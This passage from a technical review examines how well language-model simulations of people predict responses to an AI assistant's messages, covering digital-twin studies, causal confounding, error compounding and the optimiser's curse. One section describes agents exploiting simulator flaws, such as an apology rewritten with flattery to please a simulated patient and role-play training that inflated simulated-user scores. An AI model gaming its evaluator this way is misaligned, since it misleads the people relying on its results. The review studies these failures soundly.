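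The results were weaker for behaviour than for attitudes. The two-hour life-story interviews helped the model predict what participants would say about trust in institutions, but not what they would do in economic games, where they decided whether to share money or trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions of their choices missed by 0.27 on average when based on demographics and by 0.29 when based on interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for each game gave an error of 0.28.

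The simulated people also overreacted to experiments. Simulations based on interviews and surveys typically produced effects 4.9 times as large as the real ones, compared with 8.2 times for simulations based on demographics alone. The simulations still ranked the five experiments by effect size fairly well. An assistant with this bias might correctly predict which of two messages would work better but greatly overestimate the difference. It could then accept a real harm, such as revealing private information in the message, for a very small benefit.

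### Digital twins on new questions

A simulation built from one person's answers to predict how they would answer new questions is often called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as "by design a lossy representation", since no set of answers captures everything about someone. The question is whether a twin retains enough detail to distinguish that person from others.

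Twin-2K-500 is a public collection of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions each. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first digital twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies with people from this collection, on topics including politics, privacy, hiring by algorithm and sharing news, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers.

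Peng and colleagues used two measures. Accuracy depends on how far the twin's answer is from the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (average difference / range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The other measure is the correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

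| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, but it was almost as high when the model had no information about the person. In the clinic example, Simulator A would have an accuracy of 0.76 even though it gave everyone the same score, while Simulator B would have only 0.64. Correlation is a better test of whether a twin resembles its own person, and personal information did improve it. But a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

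A clinic might use its patients' simulated twins to predict which 10% of patients a notice would upset most, so that it could phone them. If the predicted and actual scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.20, the clinic would reach about 17% of those patients, compared with 10% if it chose at random. Even with a correlation of 0.64, which Park and colleagues report for survey questions with ordered answers, it would reach only about 42%.

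The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented. Twins tended to give more socially acceptable answers, and knew facts that their human counterparts did not. A simulated patient might therefore know she can ask for an earlier appointment and do so politely, when the real patient would assume she had to wait.

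Correlations between the twins' answers and real people's were lower when participants saw different versions of a question, as simulated people do when an agent compares drafts. In a classic experiment, but not in a new one, the twins reproduced people's well-known tendency to keep a default option. They may have repeated the published result instead of predicting behaviour. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

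Digital twins built from a person's own writing have a similar problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could use a person's text to fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. The answers often stayed close to the model's predictions for people in general. GPT-4 was the only convincing exception, though a limited one.

The studies by Park and Peng set different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Many of Park's questions concern politics, religion and family, which the interviews and other survey answers also cover. Peng's studies introduced new situations, and a clinic's message is more like those. The studies also used different models. Claude Opus 5.5 might have done better on Peng's questions, but its results in the economic games suggest that it would still have difficulty predicting behaviour.

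### Whether language models can stand in for people

Researchers disagree about what to do with simulations that are accurate in some ways and not in others. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to behave like an "average persona". In a number-choosing game, for example, GPT-4 reproduced people's most popular choices but made the unusual ones much less often than people did. Of the 21 studies of simulated people they reviewed, most compared the average with real data, but fewer than half examined the spread. Where a simulation lacks enough variety, they would limit its conclusions to general patterns in group behaviour. Such patterns could help the clinic's assistant choose a standard wording, but not decide which patients need a phone call instead.

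Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) argue in *Too Human to Model* that a simulation built from language-model characters can be too detailed to explain a social pattern and too artificial to count as real behaviour. Better data would not remove this problem. Their example is a classic model of how new products spread, which produces the whole curve from two numbers, one for advertising and one for imitation. If language-model characters replace the numbers, a short conversation has to stand for a year of social influence, and the designers have to decide what the characters may talk about and for how long.

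But Zeng and colleagues accept language models where wording matters, events unfold at their natural speed, and characters don't need to change over many years. Predicting a patient's reply to a text message meets all three conditions, so their argument is no reason to avoid such predictions, though it doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. It applies more directly to projections that run for months or years, such as the graphs of consequences described earlier.

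Park and colleagues, by contrast, treat the errors as something researchers can measure and reduce. They tracked eight distortions, including too little variety and exaggerated effects. Using interviews and surveys together typically removed about half the distortion found in demographic simulation. Fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers removed about 69%. Neither method made the simulated people less rational in the economic games. Zhou and colleagues also defend simulation for fast, repeatable tests, provided real people then repeat a smaller set of tasks and the researchers report whether the conclusions still hold.

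Both sides want simulations compared with real people before anyone relies on them. They differ mainly on whether giving a model more information about a person will overcome its default tendencies. Park's results show that it can for attitudes. Defenders of simulation have yet to show the same for people's reactions to an agent's actions. Companies are already selling the method, and Peng and colleagues note that a start-up based on the interview study raised $100 million.

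### Groups and situations

Fidelity matters most for people whom a wrong prediction could seriously harm, and these studies cover such people unevenly.

| Group or situation | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Conflict and complaints | Twins matched individuals better than usual on survey questions about conflict. In live conversations, simulated customers complained less than real ones. |
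| People with less education or income | Peng and colleagues found twins less accurate for them. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and surveys together narrowed the gaps. |
| Racial groups in the US | In Park and colleagues' study, accuracy differed by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points between the best and worst predicted groups. Using interviews alone widened the gap. |
| Minority cultures and languages | Park and colleagues worked only in English, and 89% of Zhou and colleagues' participants had English as their main language. |
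| Children | Park and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues recruited only adults. |
| Acute distress | The live conversations were about matters such as bookings, returns, travel and gifts, not crises. |

Interviews improved accuracy overall, but more for some racial groups than for others. Averages for a racial group can also hide differences in language, religion or migration history, any of which could change how someone reads an apology from a clinic.

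Evidence about distress is especially hard to collect because researchers can't ethically send frightening messages to vulnerable people to see how they react. They could study past conversations, with consent, or ask patients and crisis workers to judge simulated reactions, though these judges can miss the same rare reactions that the simulator misses. A simulator's good score with adult customers gives a clinic little reason to trust its forecasts for a child or a patient in crisis.

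## Testing forecasts of the effect of an agent's own action

A simulator can imitate people well and still be wrong about how they would respond to a different message. To choose between two drafts, the clinic's assistant needs to know how the patient would respond if it sent each one. Past conversations provide some evidence, but they can mislead because the people in them had reasons for what they said.

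### Observed and assigned actions

Suppose a developer has transcripts of 1,000 negotiations that read alike up to a certain point, after which half the negotiators made a concession and half repeated their offer. In 500 of the negotiations, the other side was already nodding along at that point, but the transcripts don't record this. Negotiators who saw the nodding usually made a small concession to close the deal.

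| Situation | Conceded | Then agreed | Repeated offer | Then agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement near | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Agreement distant | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| **All** | **500** | **340 (68%)** | **500** | **160 (32%)** |

Within each situation, conceding made no difference at all. Concessions preceded agreement more often only because negotiators made them when agreement was already near. A model that learns from the transcripts can't see this, so it learns the bottom row:

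P(agree | h, concede) = 0.68

P(agree | h, do(concede)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50

h is the history of the conversation. The first line is the probability of agreement after the concessions that negotiators chose to make. In the second line, "do" means that someone sets the action regardless of the situation, as an agent would if it conceded every time. When the offer is repeated, the probability of agreement is 0.32 in the recordings and 0.50 when an agent chooses to repeat it.

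If a deal is worth $100 to the agent without a concession and $80 with one, conceding lowers the expected value from $50 to $40, but the recorded rates make it look like an increase from $32 to $54.40. Testing the model on more transcripts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same habits would produce the same percentages. The error can even make an effect appear reversed. If nurses save their gentlest wording for frightened patients, a model could learn that gentle wording causes distress.

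Choosing the action at random keeps the situation from influencing the choice. Without randomisation, the history has to include whatever influenced both the choice and the response, and the data have to contain enough examples of each action. An AI assistant's logs may come closer to meeting the first requirement than a human negotiator's, because the assistant chose its words from the transcript alone. But if it almost always concedes at a certain point, its logs contain little evidence of what would happen if it didn't.

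Pham and colleagues avoid the problem by running each action 50 times, regardless of which action an agent would have chosen. However, the counterparts in those runs were language models rather than people.

### How often researchers have tested this

Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for tests on real people. They required three things of a single experiment:

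- The system or the experimenter selected the action.
- A real person responded.
- A model used the action to forecast that response, and the researchers scored the forecast against what the person did.

The model could use only information available when the system chose the action, and it could not train on a response until the researchers had scored its forecast of that response.

Jiang and Wang classified 113 works published from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 106 reported an evaluation that fitted one of four kinds:

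| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieves its goal | 40 |
| What follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responds to an action that the system or experimenter selected | 9 |

All nine studies of people's responses to selected actions involved robots or tutoring, and only two also scored a forecast that met the conditions. One of the other seven predicted people's trust in a robot from the outcome of its latest action, which the robot couldn't have known before acting. Another measured how well a model fitted responses it had already learned from.

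Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that qualified. The 25 include the systems of Zhou, Fei, Hwang and Luo described earlier, whose results in SOTOPIA and similar tests don't count because no real person was responding. Qiu and colleagues came closest with a 2023 study in which 16 people played a game with the system. They reported the game results and people's ratings, but did not score the system's forecasts of what the players believed.

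The audit has several weaknesses. Language models proposed the classifications, and one of the two authors, who knew the expected result, reviewed them. The other author independently regraded only the decisive cases, agreeing on seven of the nine grades and identifying the same two studies. After assembling the sample, the authors also broadened their inclusion rule to cover 19 works that didn't score any prediction about another agent. Without those works, the count is two studies in 87 instead of two in 106.

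A bigger concern is that Jiang and Wang may well have missed other qualifying studies. The original searches found neither of the two they identified, which they found only by looking specifically for work of that kind. They therefore make no claim about the whole field, or about whether language models could pass such a test. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023), which they don't cite, may also qualify. It collected people's choices in a mobile game against artificial experts and tried to predict how people would respond to unfamiliar experts.

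### Forecasting trust in a robot

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), one of the two qualifying studies, forecast how watching a robot succeed or fail would change people's trust in it. The 32 participants watched a real robot do household jobs, such as picking up a lemon, and a simulated car drive and park in virtual reality.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do each of three tasks, watched it attempt two other tasks, then rated the same three again. The researchers programmed the outcomes and randomly assigned which kind of task each participant saw and whether the robot succeeded or failed at both. Trust changed more for tasks that resembled the ones people had watched. Success at a hard task also raised trust in easier tasks more readily than success at an easy task raised trust in harder ones.

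Soh and colleagues then trained several models to predict the ratings from short descriptions of the tasks and from what each participant had watched. They tested the models on participants left out of the training. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these were the average errors:

| Model | Household | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Same trust throughout | 0.249 | 0.266 |
| One overall level of trust, updated after each demonstration | 0.182 | 0.208 |
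| Trust that varies by task (best model) | 0.158 | 0.172 |

The best model was off by about one point on the seven-point scale. It was about as accurate on tasks left out of training, but it also predicted high trust (0.83) in the robot's ability to "navigate to the moon".

These errors don't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, because the scoring included ratings that people gave before watching any. The forecasts also took the robot's success or failure as given. A robot deciding whether to demonstrate picking up a glass doesn't know whether it will drop it, so it would need to weigh the forecasts for both outcomes. The participants only reported their trust and had nothing at stake if they were wrong.

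### A better predictor that chose worse lessons

The other qualifying study, *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014), used Refraction, a game in which children learn fractions by splitting laser beams to power spaceships. Many players give up early. At six points in the game, an agent chose which concept to teach next, such as halves or ninths. Its reward was the number of concepts a player completed after the first.

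For about six weeks, the game picked each concept at random from those allowed at that point, and about 11,300 players reached the first choice. Because the choices were random, the records show what happens when an agent sets the action.

Mandel and colleagues used the records to train models that sort players into hidden states and estimate how each concept moves players between them. The states might correspond to being engaged or frustrated. The models predicted what a player would do next, including whether they would quit. The researchers scored each model by likelihood, the probability it gave to what players outside its training data did. They also had each model choose concepts, and used the random records to estimate the reward of its choices.

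This estimate relied on importance sampling, which gives each player a weight:

weight = P(choices under the new policy) / P(choices under the random policy)

If the game picked at random from five concepts and the new policy would always pick halves, each player who got halves gets a weight of five and every other player gets a weight of zero. The weighted average estimates the reward if the game had used the new policy for every player.

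As the number of hidden states rose from 5 to 20, the predictions kept improving, but the estimated reward peaked sharply at 10. The researchers scored the models on players who were not in the training data, so the larger models were not simply memorising. Mandel and colleagues explain that likelihood measures how well a model predicts everything a player does, including details that don't affect which concept to teach. They compare this to a tea-making robot that models the exact temperature of lukewarm water when it only needs to know whether the water is boiling.

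An invented example from the clinic shows how this can happen. Two models predict whether a patient's reply will open with a greeting and whether she will rebook. Whichever draft she gets, Model A assigns a probability of 0.9 to what she does about the greeting and 0.5 to what she does about rebooking. Model B assigns 0.5 and 0.7, and its rebooking forecast depends on the draft. Multiplying each pair gives a likelihood of 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B. A is the better predictor overall, but it can't help choose a draft because its rebooking forecast is the same for every draft.

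The finding rests on one comparison of four model sizes, and the lower rewards are estimates. Of the policies from those models, only the 10-state policy went on to a live test. The test ran it and three other policies on 500 new players each, and its reward was 32% higher than that of either random choice or the order designed by the game's makers. The rewards of all four policies tested fell within the ranges that importance sampling had predicted.

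### Realistic answers and accurate effects

A larger and more recent comparison found a similar mismatch in language models. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 participants across 62 countries in a randomised experiment on 11 ways to change climate attitudes and behaviour. They used three small language models to simulate each participant's answers, then compared the simulated answers and the simulated effects of the interventions with the real ones.

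The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a scale from 0 to 100, barely worse than those of two standard regression models trained on human data. But their predictions of the average effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the realism of the answers was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the predicted effects (a correlation of 0.10).

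Li and Ji then chose prompts as a developer might, by testing them on people who had received no intervention. The best-performing prompt included answers from similar respondents. It made the simulated individual answers more realistic, but increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A clinic that tuned its simulated patients to sound more like real ones could likewise make its predictions of a treatment's effects less accurate.

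Forecasts of average effects can still be good. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economics experiments, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to forecast the effects before they could have seen the results. On 862 effects from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ on an outcome). When the average effect from the other papers was used as the forecast, half were within 0.082. Vivalt also reports that the models' forecast ranges were about as reliable as stated.

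Vivalt used much newer models than Li and Ji did, and asked the models for the size of an effect instead of simulating people one by one and comparing the results. Either difference might explain the better performance. The clinic's assistant could also estimate directly how many more patients in 100 would rebook with the second draft. The estimate would still be an average, not a forecast for one patient.

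### A proposed negotiation experiment

Jiang and Wang have designed, but not yet run, an experiment to test forecasts of individual responses in conversation. A person negotiates with an AI system, which sends one of two prepared messages at a turn fixed in advance by a rule. In one message the system concedes an item, and in the other it repeats the offer with a justification. Participants learn about both messages when they consent to take part.

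Before the system picks a message, three predictors record the probability that the participant will accept on the next turn:

- **History only** uses the conversation so far.
- **Action only** uses the average acceptance rate for each message.
- **History and action** uses both, and makes a forecast for each message.

The researchers train all three on other participants and then freeze them. A random draw with equal chances selects the message, and the system delivers it word for word. Accepting counts as 1, and refusing or walking out counts as 0.

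The Brier score measures the error of each forecast:

score = (p − Y)²

Here p is the forecast probability and Y is the result, either 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a participant receives the concession and the predictors have given the forecasts in the table below, which are invented. The last column shows the average score over many such participants if 80% of them accept.

| Predictor | Forecast | Score if she accepts | Score if she refuses | Average score |
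|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Action only | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| History and action | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The predictor with both kinds of information does best on average but does worst whenever someone refuses. Exaggerating a forecast doesn't improve the score, since a forecast of 1.00 would average 0.20.

To pass, the predictor that sees both the conversation and the message has to beat the history-only and action-only predictors by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Beating the first shows that knowing the message helps, and beating the second shows that knowing the conversation also helps, so the model hasn't just learned which message works better on average.

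The model trained on the 1,000 invented negotiations would fail a test in which a random draw picks the message. On recordings like those it was trained on, its forecasts of 0.68 and 0.32 would average a Brier score of 0.218, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.50. With the random draw, the true rate is 0.50 for both messages, and the model's score would worsen to 0.282.

Missing replies could distort the result, so Jiang and Wang would calculate it twice, filling in each missing reply first with the answer least favourable to the full predictor and then with the most favourable. Suppose 90 of 100 replies arrive, and on those the full predictor beats the history-only one by an average of 0.05. If the forecasts for the other ten were the same as those in the table, each missing reply could add 0.21 to the full predictor's total advantage or subtract 0.39. The average advantage over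 all 100 would then lie between 0.006 and 0.066, so the missing replies alone couldn't reverse the result.

### Later turns, rare harm and dangerous situations

Passing this test would be evidence that an agent can forecast the effects of two fixed messages in one kind of negotiation. A language-model agent usually writes something new each time, and its forecasts for new wording might be less accurate. People who know they are in a study and which messages to expect may also respond differently from people bargaining over a real bill.

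The test stops at the next reply, so it would miss a participant who accepts and later backs out. Researchers could randomise several turns in a row, but two possible messages at each of ten turns make 1,024 sequences, and a trial with 2,000 people would have about two people for each. Mandel and colleagues could estimate rewards from random records partly because their game had only six choices.

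Failing to forecast a rare harm would barely change a model's Brier score. If a message causes severe distress in 1% of people, a model that correctly forecasts 1% has an average score of 0.0099, and a model that forecasts 0% scores 0.0100. A logarithmic score, like the likelihood that Mandel and colleagues used, would give the second model an infinite penalty if a case occurred. But a small trial could easily include no such case, as could the 50 simulated runs in the earlier example of the two drafts.

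Some choices are also too dangerous to randomise. A clinic can't randomly assign patients to learn about a worrying biopsy result from a text message or a nurse. It could randomise between wordings that its nurses consider equally safe, but this would leave the forecasts for riskier messages untested. For those, it would have to rely on records of what nurses chose and why, so that researchers could compare patients in similar situations. If a nurse phoned because a patient had sounded afraid but didn't record that reason, the records would have the same flaw as the 1,000 negotiations.

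## How prediction errors grow and mislead the choice of action

Jiang and Wang's test covers only the next reply, so a model could pass it and still be unreliable several turns later. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of predicting each turn of a conversation correctly, independently of the other turns. It would predict ten turns in a row correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and twenty in a row about 36% of the time. To predict all ten correctly 95% of the time, it would need about 99.5% accuracy on each turn.

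Real errors are rarely independent. An early mistake usually makes later ones more likely, because the model goes on to predict replies to things the patient never said. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) distinguishes "response error", a wrong prediction of what happens in a given state, from "state-displacement error", the effect of having drifted into the wrong state. For example, if a curt notice makes a patient furious but the simulated patient is only disappointed, the next prediction may be right for a disappointed patient but useless for predicting how the real patient will respond.

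Errors can also cancel out. A model may fail to predict that a patient will complain about the wait but still correctly predict that she will rebook. But longer forecasts tend to be worse, as Zhao and colleagues found when they measured how many risks models recognised at later steps.

### The simulation lemma

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how far small errors at each step can distort the predicted value of a policy. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step:

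|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2 × (1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's true value, meaning its expected total reward with later rewards discounted, and V̂ is the value the model predicts. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step. ε_T is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. If a model puts 5% of the probability on the wrong states, ε_T is 0.10, because the wrong states get 0.05 too much and the right ones get 0.05 too little. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter.

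Errors in predicting rewards add up in proportion to the number of steps simulated. Errors in predicting what happens next can grow with the square of that number, because an early error can affect the predicted reward at every later step.

Lobel and Parr show that the original limit is often far too loose, because it adds a fresh error at every step even after the whole prediction has gone wrong. They track the overlap instead, which is the share of probability that the model and reality still have in common:

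overlap after t steps ≥ (1 − ε_T / 2)^t

With ε_T at 0.10, the overlap after ten steps is at least 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. This is the same figure as in the first example, but it doesn't depend on the errors being independent. The resulting limit on the value error is the tightest possible:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ × (1 − ε_T / 2))

These are the two limits when the model predicts rewards perfectly and ε_T is 0.10:

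| Steps that matter | Highest possible value | Original limit on the error | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (γ = 0.90) | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 20 (γ = 0.95) | 20 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 100 (γ = 0.99) | 100 | 495 | 83 |

For 100 steps, the original limit is almost five times the highest possible value, so it rules nothing out. The tightest limit does rule some values out, but it is hardly reassuring.

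*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the growth quadratic and gives this as the reason some researchers keep rollouts below about ten steps. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) calls the same result linear because it measures the error relative to the highest possible value, which itself grows with the horizon. In the table, the original limit is 45% of the highest possible value for ten steps and 95% for twenty.

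Jiang notes that methods without a world model usually accumulate errors at least as fast as methods with one, and suggests that world models have a worse reputation because of how developers train them. Developers train many models to predict a single next state that is as close as possible to the true one. If half of patients reply warmly and half angrily, such a model may predict a reply in between that no patient would write, and every later prediction builds on that reply.

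An agent that uses the model to choose can lose up to twice the limit, because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. But Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* that errors don't change the choice, and the agent loses nothing, when the gap between the two best actions is more than twice the largest error in their predicted values.

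All these results describe the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. A clinic also couldn't calculate its own limit, because it would need to know the model's largest error for any patient in any state of mind.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Choosing the action with the highest prediction favours overestimates, even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes ten drafts, each of which would lead 70% of patients to rebook. It simulates each draft 50 times with a simulator that is right on average. The estimates still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, which here is about 10 percentage points. The assistant therefore picks a draft that it predicts will bring back about 80% of patients,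 when the actual rate is 70%.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for the average overestimate, which rises from 0.56 standard deviations for two options to 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The general proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large as the error for the truly best option, which averages zero.

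The optimizer's curse is weaker when some options really are better than others, but the 2006 paper overstated how much weaker. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected disappointment for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share their errors. If a simulator overrates every draft by 10 points, the drafts keep the same order, but the error still affects the assistant's comparison between sending the best draft and sending nothing.

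The problem gets worse when the model predicts the effects of some actions less accurately than others. Suppose ten drafts are equally good, and the standard deviation of the prediction error is 1 point for nine ordinary drafts but 5 points for an unusual one. An agent that picks the draft with the highest predicted score would choose the unusual one about 38% of the time instead of 10%, and when it did, the predicted score would be about 5 points too high on average. Such an agent thus tends to choose actions whose effects its model predicts poorly.

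*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small test. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on fresh questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

Hu and Tang also calculate the average overestimate when an agent acts only if an action looks better than doing nothing. Suppose an action is really worse than doing nothing by one standard deviation of the prediction error. It passes the check only when the error is in its favour and larger than one standard deviation. In those cases, the agent overestimates the action by 1.53 standard deviations on average, even if it considered no other actions.

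Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for better predictions. In a simplified calculation by Lee and colleagues, a judge that picks the better of two options 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge that is right 79.4% of the time and chooses from only eight.

### Agents that exploit a simulator's flaws

An agent that searches long enough can find actions that succeed only because its model is wrong. In an early example from *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs in the video game Doom by having it practise inside a learned model of the game. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent learned to put out incoming fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

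Ha and Schmidhuber made such flaws harder to exploit by adding randomness to the model's predictions, though this also made them somewhat less realistic. Their companion paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that with very little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it learned nothing about dodging from practising against them.

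Newer models have similar flaws. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model of a robot arm predicted that the arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp had missed. Better planning can't fix this, so the researchers ran the planner in the actual test environment, retrained the model on the results, including the failures, and then retrained the planner. On hard tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. A clinic that used this method would have to send patients messages that its simulator wrongly predicted would work, then retrain the simulator on the resulting harm.

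*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares failed plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to give a wrong answer. Its test executes the plan after every round of a search to check whether the plan itself is improving or only its predicted score. An assistant could make the same mistake if it rewrote an apology until the simulated patient was delighted, but the final version contained flattery that a real patient would find insincere. Suh and colleagues' role-play training fits this pattern because it greatly raised the assistant's score with the simulated user but not its appeal to people.

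*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that, outside trivial cases, exploitability is essentially unavoidable if the agent can choose from a large enough range of policies. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety.

But the definition counts even the smallest reversal, and the agent may never face the choice where it occurs. The paper therefore also considers a relaxed version that ignores small losses, and it derives a horizon within which an agent can avoid larger ones. A clinic's assistant that must pick from five approved messages has far fewer chances to find a flaw than one that can write anything.

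### Errors particular to people

Some errors would remain even if a model had learned everything in its data, because people have private goals that the agent can't see. Suppose 70% of patients want the earliest new appointment and 30% have decided to change clinics and want their records, but nothing in their files or messages distinguishes the two groups. An assistant that offers everyone an early appointment will be wrong for 30% of them. Lee and colleagues prove that more simulation can't remove these errors, because a prediction calculated from information the agent already has adds no new evidence.

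People also adapt to the agent, like the patient who starts complaining once she notices that patients who seem likely to complain get the warmest apologies. Chu and colleagues use the term "evolver" for a system that revises its own model when it keeps making wrong predictions. Such a system would still need time to detect the change, and patients could adapt again.

A prediction can also change the thing it predicts. Suppose a clinic double-books the slots of patients who it predicts won't turn up. Those who do come have to wait longer, so more of them stay away next time. In an invented example, the true rate of missed appointments depends on the predicted rate:

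true rate = 0.10 + 0.5 × predicted rate

If the clinic starts by predicting that 10% of appointments will be missed, the true rate is 15%. When it updates its prediction to 15%, the true rate rises to 17.5%, and so on until both settle at 20%. The model is now accurate, but half of the missed appointments happen because the clinic acts on its predictions.

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it forecasts. For example, the assistant predicts that a text would distress a patient, so a nurse calls her instead, and she stays calm. If the clinic then trains its model on the outcome without recording the call, the model learns that patients like her are at low risk, and the assistant sends the text next time.

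### What the remedies cost

Keeping rollouts short limits how far errors can grow. Under the tightest version of the lemma, the predicted reward at step t can be wrong by up to 1 − 0.95^t, if ε_T is 0.10 and the model predicts rewards correctly in each state. This bound exceeds 0.5 from the fourteenth step, so always guessing a reward of 0.5 would then have a smaller worst-case error. If the model misplaced 20% of the probability at each step instead of 5%, the bound would exceed 0.5 from the fourth step. But a short rollout misses later harm, such as the patient who answers "ok" and never rebooks. Planning again after each real reply helps, but the agent can't undo a message it has already sent.

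Lee and colleagues skip the rollout. They trained a model to pick the better of two machine-learning programs, using 5,000 pairs labelled by which program had scored higher when run. It was right on 79.4% of new pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. Its accuracy was 71.5% when neither program was in its training data. A clinic would need thousands of real comparisons between messages to train such a model, and staff would have no forecast to check.

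Another remedy is to train several models and see whether they agree. An agent can then subtract a penalty for disagreement:

score = m − λ × s

Here m is the average of the models' predictions, s is their standard deviation, and a higher λ makes the agent more cautious. Suppose three models predict that 74%, 75% and 76% of patients would rebook after draft A, and that 55%, 90% and 95% would after draft B. B has the higher average, 80% compared with 75%. With λ at 1, A scores 74.2 and B scores 62.2, but with λ below about 0.29, B scores higher. The designers have to choose λ, since they can't derive it from the predictions.

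Running three models takes about three times as much computation as running one, and the models may agree because they share a mistake. Three language models trained on similar text could all predict a polite reply from a patient who would be angry. Penalizing disagreement between the models also steers the agent towards familiar actions. If the models disagree about every message to patients who speak a minority language, the assistant may keep sending those patients the blandest message or nothing at all.

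Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before the simulation:

corrected estimate = m₀ + (d² / (d² + e²)) × (estimate − m₀)

m₀ is the earlier expectation, d is how much the true values of different actions typically vary, and e is the typical error of an estimate. In the example of the ten drafts, e is 6.5 points. If the clinic knew that drafts usually differ by only about 3 points, it would shrink a 10-point lead to 1.8 points. Hu and Tang found that a similar correction reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 points to 0.6 in one test with 16 questions. Ben-Haim's objection is that someone has to supply the earlier expectations, and a clinic may have little basis for them.

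The assistant could instead simulate the winning draft again with 50 new runs. This removes the bias from picking the luckiest of ten, but not the simulator's own errors. If the simulated patients are more forgiving than real ones, the new runs will still make the draft look better than it is.

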